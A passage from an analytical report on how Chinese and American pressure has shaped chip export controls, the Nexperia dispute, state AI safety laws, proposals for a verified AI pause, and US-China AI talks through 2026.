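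China did not get the company back, either. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia and upheld Zhang's suspension (Dutch News, *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). By then the company had in effect split. Its Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese unit in late October 2025, and the unit had turned to stockpiles and local suppliers. A source close to the matter told AFP in 2026 that the unit's main packaging plant was running at 60 to 70 per cent of its original capacity, and that the unit could make most of its chips entirely in China in the second half of the year (The Standard, *Nexperia's China unit nears fully local production of chips*).

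Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its 2025 accounts after the split. The $1.18 billion in one-off losses was nearly three times its 2025 operating income before such items, which was about $414 million. Revenue barely changed, at $2.04 billion, but the split affected only the last quarter of the year.

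Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November 2026 that the company's Dutch and Chinese halves could still reunite, and that the Dutch business had gained customers who wanted a supply chain independent of China, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). China could therefore do less damage by blocking Nexperia's exports again, and Europe could do less by withholding wafers.

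### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Chinese pressure has had less visible effect on Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment than it had in the Nexperia dispute. The controls have developed over several years, while the Nexperia dispute arose suddenly over one company.

In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Dutch government published its rules at the end of June, and Japan's took effect in July. In early July, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium. The trade journal WorldECR (2025) describes China's controls as direct retaliation for Japan's decision to join the United States and the Netherlands. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands withdrew its restrictions.

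The Dutch government thus kept one measure that China opposed and suspended another. China's retaliation differed in the two cases. The minerals controls of 2023 required exporters to obtain licences, so buyers might still get supplies and had time to look for other suppliers. The block on Nexperia stopped chips that car makers could not replace until a substitute had passed reliability tests, and some factories had only days of stock left. The equipment controls were also part of an arrangement with two other governments, whereas the Netherlands issued the Nexperia order alone.

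China gave Japan a more specific warning in 2024. Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024) reported in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* that Beijing had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Several senior Chinese officials had repeated the threat in meetings with their Japanese counterparts. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that China might respond by cutting off minerals needed to make cars, according to Dawn's *China warns Japan of retaliation over potential new chip curbs*.

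This evidence is useful because governments rarely reveal such warnings, though it rests on unnamed sources. It also indicates how a threat can reach ministers through a domestic company. Toyota's role was similar to the one Airbus played in the dispute over the EU's aviation charge. A large exporter that fears for its supplies will lobby its own government, so Beijing does not need to make a public threat.

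Seven months later, in April 2025, Japan expanded its controls anyway. It announced restrictions on more than ten further items, including some chip-testing equipment, photomasks (the stencils for printing circuits) and tools that reduce errors in lithography, to take effect on 28 May. Bloomberg Law's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025) reports that China's Commerce Ministry promised "necessary measures" in return. Hamamoto (2026), writing on a company blog, counts four rounds of tightening in Japan between July 2023 and February 2026.

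The warning did not stop Japan from tightening its controls, but it may have delayed or narrowed them. The 2024 warning covered servicing as well as sales, while Japan's April 2025 announcement was about equipment. Servicing matters because Chinese factories cannot keep advanced machines running for long without it. Knowing whether Japan left something out because of China would require seeing what Washington had asked for and what Japanese officials drafted before the warning.

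### A minerals cut-off over something else

China did restrict mineral exports to Japan because of a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might respond militarily to an attack on the island. On 6 January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry tightened controls on exports to Japan of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, with immediate effect (Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan urges China to drop controls on dual-use exports*).

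The ministry named no specific goods, but its definition of dual-use items covers rare earths, gallium, germanium, graphite, magnets and advanced manufacturing equipment, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*. By 9 January China had begun to restrict exports of heavy rare earths, the scarcer group that helps magnets withstand heat, and of powerful magnets that contain them. On 24 February it banned exports of dual-use items to 20 Japanese entities that it said supplied Japan's military. Tokyo called the February measures "absolutely unacceptable" and demanded their withdrawal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Export Controls on Japanese Firms*.

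These events weaken the case for conceding to China on chip controls, because Beijing may retaliate later over something else. If Japan had abandoned its controls on chipmaking equipment in 2024 to protect its supply of minerals, it could still have lost that supply in 2026 over a remark about Taiwan.

The opposite is also possible, because Japanese companies now know that China will carry out a threat of this kind and may press their government harder to avoid a second dispute. The two effects could cancel out, or their relative strength could depend on the industry. A car maker whose Chinese supply is still intact has much more to lose from another dispute than a magnet maker that has already lost its supply.

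### Companies between two laws

In April 2026 China issued two sets of regulations that could reach companies in third countries. *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026), a Reuters timeline published by The Straits Times, describes both. The regulations of 7 April let the authorities investigate and act against foreign countries, companies and international organisations that "adopt discriminatory measures" and undermine China's industrial and supply chains. The regulations of 13 April authorise countermeasures against foreign states for "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning the application of a state's law beyond its borders.

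American export law often works this way. Under its de minimis thresholds, for example, a product made abroad can need an American licence if enough of its value comes from controlled American parts. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Beijing could use the 13 April regulations against the effects of this kind of rule. *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (Kumar, 2026) traces China's economic weapons back to its National Security Law of 2015 and notes that some of them copy American ones.

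A data centre in Malaysia that rents thousands of Nvidia chips to a Chinese internet company needs a licence to continue under the American remote access rule. If it drops the customer to keep its American suppliers, Chinese authorities could treat that as discrimination and investigate the data centre. If it keeps the customer without a licence, it breaks American law and may lose access to new chips.

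The threat that the Chinese regulations pose to a company depends on whether officials use their powers and on what the company has at stake in China. A data centre operator that buys American chips and has one Chinese customer can lose that customer, but a manufacturer with factories in China can lose much more.

Nexperia's lawsuits are an early example of such conflicts. On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ruled that Wingtech must withdraw two claims it had brought in a court in Dongguan, in southern China. Wingtech says that it faces fines of up to €300 million in total, that it will appeal, and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. A Dongguan court had already frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Each court can enforce its decision only against property and people within its jurisdiction,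 so the company's two halves are likely to separate further.

### Malaysia and Singapore

The remote access rule's licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries exempts American buyers. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, this creates a two-tier system in Singapore, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep importing chips without a licence but local operators need one. An adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* expected the rule to affect operators with Chinese customers most. He expected it also to affect telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips, and to delay new projects with Chinese links by months.

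Malaysia accepted the US rule on AI chips at once. Its trade minister said on 18 November that data centres should comply (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). A week later its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and added that the government was tightening its own controls. Data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. But the Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the rule would reduce economic growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

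Singapore's response was more guarded. A government spokesperson said the government did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but could help American officials check how companies there use their chips (Head Topics, *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). This position lets Singapore cooperate while saying it is upholding its own law, and may make it harder for Beijing to accuse it of enforcing American rules against Chinese companies.

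Both governments were responding mainly to American leverage. They need American chips more than they need any particular Chinese tenant, and Washington can refuse a licence at any time. The rule also gives them a reason to go further, because American officials will consider the quality of a country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when they decide on licences (The National Law Review (2026)). This lets the United States press other governments to match its policy without a treaty. Canada's experience with its digital services tax was similar, in that the effective threat came from the partner that could withhold the most.

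### Whether diversification has worked

Japan has been reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths since 2010, when China restricted supplies during a dispute over Japan's detention of a Chinese fishing captain. The Japanese government helped finance other suppliers, especially the Australian company Lynas, and industry found ways to use less. By the usual estimates, China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 per cent around 2010 to about 60 per cent in the early 2020s.

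This is a real achievement, but more than ten years of effort removed only about a third of the dependence. The average also obscures the most serious weakness, which is that Japan continued to buy nearly all of its heavy rare earths from China. China began to restrict these materials in January 2026. Japan had diversified most in the materials that were easiest to find elsewhere, so China could still restrict those that were harder to replace.

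Partial diversification can still change a government's decision by lowering the expected harm from retaliation. Alternative supplies and a stockpile also give a government more time to respond. The car makers least worried about Nexperia in October 2025 were those with enough chips to wait, and the truce came before they ran out.

Under pressure to diversify, Nexperia's Dutch business is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers, according to Evertiq. But European car makers did not find a workaround for the shortage until January 2026, about three months after China imposed the block. A government under that kind of pressure has to decide long before new suppliers can help.

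### Joint responses so far

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to answer economic pressure on a member state with tariffs, limits on investment or exclusion from public contracts. The EU did not use it over Nexperia, likely in part because the process can take months. The European Commission must first investigate and the member states must then vote, but car makers had only enough chips for days or weeks. The instrument might deter a long campaign of pressure, but it is poorly suited to a sudden cut-off of supplies.

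In 2023 the G7 group of wealthy democracies set up a platform to coordinate responses to economic coercion, and in June 2025 its leaders agreed on a plan for critical minerals. Tan notes that the platform was meant to cover disputes like the one over Nexperia, yet the Netherlands faced China without a coordinated response. South Korea had much the same experience over the THAAD missile defence system, before the platform existed.

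In December 2025, the United States announced Pax Silica, a partnership to secure every stage of the semiconductor supply chain. It focuses on advanced AI, though Tan thinks it could also cover ordinary chips like those Nexperia makes. New plants and mines take years to build, so it is too early to judge the partnership by its results. Tan describes its purpose as strengthening supply, which would reduce the harm from retaliation, but it does not commit its members to retaliate together.

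Tan proposes such a promise, under which the allies would together restrict goods that China cannot easily replace, such as precision machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts, if Beijing stopped exports of Nexperia's chips. Tan calculates that the United States and the EU together buy over 30 per cent of China's exports, roughly twice what either buys alone. As in the three-supplier example, China would lose more by retaliating against one member. The proposal also has the same weakness. German machine-tool makers would have to give up sales because of a dispute over a Dutch company, and Tan accepts that deterrence would fail if any member defected.

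None of the joint arrangements has yet stopped China from punishing an ally. There is no particular reason to think they have prevented other cases that nobody can observe, because China has had little cause to believe that the allies would act together. The relief for Nexperia's customers came from a deal between the US and China.

### The allies' complaint and Washington's answer

Allied governments and analysts complain that Washington asks its partners to bear Chinese retaliation and then trades away its own controls. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), a brief from the EU's foreign policy institute, EUISS, urges Europe to ensure that Washington does not "disproportionately sacrifice Europe's tech interests". ECFR's *When the chips are down* describes the Dutch government as caught in the middle of the US-China trade and technology war.

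The strongest example is the sale of H200 chips to China. Factories need ASML's EUV machines to make the H200, according to Tan, and the Netherlands has given up a good deal of business by not selling those machines to China. Japan and Taiwan have made similar sacrifices. The United States then allowed Nvidia to sell China chips made with the same technology, so an American company earned money from a market that ASML had agreed to forgo.

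The Affiliates Rule is a weaker example because Washington traded away something that was hurting its ally. The Dutch government wanted an exemption from the rule, and the suspension gave Nexperia that relief for as long as it lasted. The deal that suspended the rule also restarted exports from China. The Dutch still had reason to be angry about how Washington introduced the rule. Tan says that Dutch officials knew it was coming, but that American officials presented it more like a "ransom note" than an attempt at coordination.

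The American side can also point to backfilling, in which foreign firms make the sales that export controls deny to American firms. American firms lost Chinese customers in 2022 under controls that Japan and the Netherlands did not fully match, so the allies have not borne all the losses. A government that waits for every ally to agree may wait a long time. American rules that cover foreign goods made with American technology are faster and harder to escape, as Tan concedes, though they cause more resentment.

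Official American documents nevertheless accept much of the argument for cooperation. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy says that the United States must work with its allies to keep their economies from becoming "subordinate to any competing power". The USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warned in *Chained to China* (2025) that the United States would become more dependent on Chinese supply chains unless, among other things, it coordinated more closely with its partners.

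The complaint matters because an ally's decision depends partly on how long it expects the American control to last. In the three-supplier example, suppose that an ally that joins loses 5 from punishment and 2 from lost sales. If the American control lasts, the ally also gains 10 in security, which leaves it 3 better off. If Washington later trades its control away, the ally loses 7 and gains nothing. Staying out is worth 1, the ally's share of the first mover's customers. The ally should therefore join only if it thinks the American control has more than an 80 per cent chance of surviving. After the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and the sale of H200s, few governments would be that confident about a new control.

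## Safety laws, pauses and state control of AI companies

A domestic safety law takes little away from China, unlike an export control, so officials who oppose one will probably say little about Chinese retaliation. If they mention China at all, they will probably argue that it would gain a competitive advantage while American companies slowed down.

### Why Washington opposed AI safety laws

The Trump administration's main policy document on AI fits this expectation. In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump wrote that global competitors were racing to exploit AI and that the United States had to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan told federal agencies to find and remove rules that hindered AI. TIME reported that it also threatened to limit AI-related federal money for states whose laws the administration considered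 too burdensome. The plan appealed to competitive pressure when it argued that companies needed freedom from red tape to keep the American lead. It also argued that AI was too important to smother in bureaucracy so early, a reason that could apply even if China had no AI industry.

The administration's allies in Congress had already tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Trump tried again in December with an executive order. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, it directs the Justice Department to challenge AI laws in states such as California in court, and asks Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, to prepare a single federal law to replace them. The order described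 a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, but it also gave two reasons that don't depend on China, namely that fifty different sets of rules would burden start-ups and that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models.

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and Trump's objections became blunter. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). That month he also phoned Jensen Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. He said that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want it to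 happen, and that those people "could also be China" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

In that last remark, Trump was suggesting that Beijing would like Americans to turn against AI, in which case a strict safety law would please it. This portrays China as doing more than competing, but not as threatening to punish anyone.

Trump explained his position most fully in an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 8 November. He said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America in "a deep second position", and that China had none, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. The claim about China is wrong, because since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, although its rules are largely about political content. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that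 Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump replied that whatever Xi said was law there, as Lautier recounts. Competitive pressure depends on what officials believe a rival is doing, so better information about Chinese rules might ease it slightly even if China changed nothing.

Trump worried about China's reaction when he discussed chip export controls, whereas his concern with safety laws was China's place in the AI race. On 16 November, reporters asked him about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, and he answered that you don't want to "insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

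None of this proves that competitive pressure caused the federal opposition. Many AI companies and investors dislike regulation for commercial reasons. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. An official who agreed with them would find it easier to justify that position publicly by citing competition with China than by citing the companies' profits.

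### The states that legislated anyway

California rejected one AI safety bill for domestic reasons and then passed a milder one. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns.

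New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Legislators later agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, shortly after Trump's order against state AI laws. Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI. In August 2025, for example, it banned AI therapy.

The states and the federal government face the same rival in China, so their different choices must have other causes. A governor is not responsible for national security and has less reason than a president to think about China. Competitive pressure may still have influenced the content of the laws, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to disclose information and do little to slow them down. But even without China, California had a reason to avoid burdening AI companies, because many of them are based there and could leave.

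The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments to laws. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, the White House said after a meeting on 3 December 2026 that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and had committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. This complicates the argument from competition, because if audits slowed American companies enough to help China, voluntary audits would do so too. The administration may think voluntary commitments are easier to relax if China catches up, or it may object to binding rules in general.

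### What a pause would do to a rivalry

Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for a global slowdown in the development of advanced AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, endorsed it. In November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper that named MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of losing control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump had already rejected a slowdown, on the grounds that the danger was exaggerated and that China must not take the lead. His administration had no plan for a slowdown at that point and so had nothing to withdraw, which means the idea fails the first of the five tests.

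A pause would affect the two kinds of foreign pressure in opposite ways. In Fearon's model, a rival attacks because it expects to become much weaker soon. If the leading country stopped training stronger models, the rival would expect a smaller decline and have less reason to attack. In the earlier numerical example, the rival attacks if it expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.5 to below about 0.37. A pause that kept that chance at 0.45 would remove its reason to attack.

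A one-sided pause would increase competitive pressure because it reduces the leader's advantage. If American companies were a year ahead and stopped for a year while Chinese companies continued at the same pace, the American lead would disappear. If the pause lasted longer, the United States would fall behind and have its own reason to sabotage Chinese projects. The risk of preventive action could then come from the United States instead of China.

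Both countries could avoid this by pausing together, but each would have to believe that the other had really stopped. Suppose that one government faces these payoffs, which are only illustrative:

| | Rival pauses | Rival secretly continues |
|---|---|---|
| Government pauses | 10 | −20 |
| Government continues | 4 | 0 |

If the government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will keep its word, pausing is worth 7 minus 6, or 1. Continuing is worth 2.8, so the government continues. It would have to be about 77 per cent sure before a pause became the better choice. If inspectors would find a secret project early, cutting the loss from being deceived from 20 to 5, the government would need to be only about 45 per cent sure. Inspections would also make cheating less rewarding, which should make the rival more likely to keep its word.

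However, a government that thinks AI is fairly safe would not agree to pause even with inspections. If a joint pause were worth only 2 to it, it would do better to continue whether or not its rival paused. Trump has said both that China would take the lead and that fears of a takeover are a hoax, and inspections would address only the first point.

Verification also affects the risk of preventive attack. A pause leaves the chips and researchers in place, so either country could resume training suddenly, and Powell's model implies that sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous. A government that could not tell whether its rival had restarted training might attack because of a false alarm.

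### What inspectors would have to check

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system that could give governments this kind of assurance. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that made the computing limit easier to evade, and let other countries check their compliance. Barnett concludes that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification, because a country that slows down alone risks falling behind.

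The restrictions on research are necessary because a computing limit becomes weaker as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training time stayed the same, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slower rate, or about 28 at the faster rate. Inspectors have a good chance of finding 11,000 chips, but 28 would be much harder to find because they would fit in an ordinary office.

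Governments would find some of the checks hard to accept. They would have to show that they were not hiding large numbers of chips at military sites. If nobody trusted the monitoring equipment, they might have to switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they were off. Switching them off would also stop people from using existing models.

A pause would be much easier to verify if it began before any developer had trained a dangerous model. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training, but only a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, the developer's government may be unable to prove to anyone else that every copy is gone.

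### The US-China dialogue

Talks between Washington and Beijing have so far had much more modest aims. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that the two sides would set up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

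Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first talks had taken place by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that, after Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would also use the dialogue to try to prevent misunderstandings and share good practice in testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

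Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and made few concrete results public. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

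In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire suggested that the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He thought cooperation was harder because China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, but that talking could still help both governments understand the risks.

Even the incident channel would need some domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to share with each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. California's SB 53 already requires incident reports, but they go to the state's emergency services office. An agreement with a rival could therefore give Washington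 a reason to adopt a federal rule.

If the two governments ever write the joint guardrails, these would help test how sincerely opponents of AI rules cite competition with China. New Zealand revived its tobacco law once the legal threat had receded. Similarly, a president who opposed AI rules mainly because China had none should accept them more readily once China agreed to the same ones. Trump's tone softened in November, but this may have had other causes. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and KJZZ reports that growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so it is too early to say how he would respond to a real agreement.

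### Proposals for a national AI project

The fear of falling behind China discourages safety laws, but it has also been used to argue for more state control of AI. In November 2024 the USCC, which advises Congress on China, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Such a programme would be a much larger intervention in the industry than a safety law. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that countries that were first to exploit rapid technological change could often shift the global balance of power.

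Trump used the same comparison a year later when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, but the mission is very different. The Department of Energy is combining its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI research on subjects such as energy and new materials. Private companies are partners and keep control of their own models.

The US government has interfered more directly with individual companies in 2026. It blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. KJZZ reports that in November Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States. These steps increase the state's power over developers without merging them into a single project.

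Katzke and Futerman warn that a race to superintelligence gives the rival a reason to fight. This warning applies much more to the commission's proposal than to these smaller steps. Publicly announcing a national project could increase the risk of conflict, because Chinese officials would learn that the US government expected superintelligence to bring decisive military power and was acting on that belief. Those who had doubted that superintelligence was coming might change their minds.

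Barnett and Scher similarly rate the risk of war as medium if private companies keep leading AI development under light regulation, and high under a national project. They list "less international provocation" among the advantages of the private approach. But they think a national project would make it easier to apply safeguards and to stop dangerous models from spreading. A rival might also find one project easier to inspect than a dozen companies.

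If Beijing believed that Washington could take over the leading AI companies within weeks, it might fear them almost as much as it would fear a state project. The argument that a state project would provoke Beijing is strongest if the project would also sharply speed up American AI development, because that would bring the shift in power sooner.

It is hard to tell whether fear of sabotage has discouraged officials from centralising AI development. There are other reasons not to centralise it, including the principled support for private companies in the Action Plan and the cost, since investors currently pay for most of the work. As with other threats, officials who did fear sabotage would have good reason to keep quiet, so their silence would prove very little. The commission's recommendation is slightly better evidence, since it indicates that fear of provoking China did not stop an official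 body from publicly proposing such a project.

### How China responded to American controls

American export controls are the foreign intervention that Beijing has had to plan around since 2022. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The following month Reuters reported that companies seeking approval for new chipmaking capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

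These rules seem to harden an older policy. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*, aimed to replace foreign technology. American controls strengthened the case for a domestic chip industry because Chinese companies could no longer rely on deliveries from Nvidia. According to TechRadar, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Trump made a similar argument for selling older chips to China, telling reporters that if the United States did not, "they'll make them themselves".

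Chinese suppliers cannot yet replace all the foreign machines, so officials relax the equipment rule for advanced production lines, according to Reuters. American controls have therefore restricted what China can build, but there is little sign that they have made its government more cautious about AI. The raid on Osiraq had a similar effect on Iraq, which lost a reactor and became more determined to build a bomb.

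The chip controls also differ from the threats that have worked in other disputes. The United States told Canada to drop a particular tax, and Canada could end the dispute by doing so. The United States has not offered to lift its main chip controls in return for a change in Chinese AI policy. China has no demand to meet, so it makes sense for it to spend its money on becoming less vulnerable.

### American pressure on European rules

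The United States has made the kind of threat to the EU and Britain that is missing from the American debate about safety laws. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That August, Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. A European government that depends on American chips has to take such a threat seriously.

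The EU has since postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the necessary technical standards were not ready. The Act's obligations for developers of large models already apply, as Lautier notes, even though they affect American companies most. If fear of Washington had been the main reason for the delay, the EU would have had more to gain by postponing those obligations instead.

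The British government delayed a planned AI bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align themselves with the Trump administration and also worried that a law would make the country less attractive to AI companies. A promise from Washington not to retaliate would have eased any worry about the administration's reaction, but not the worry about deterring companies.
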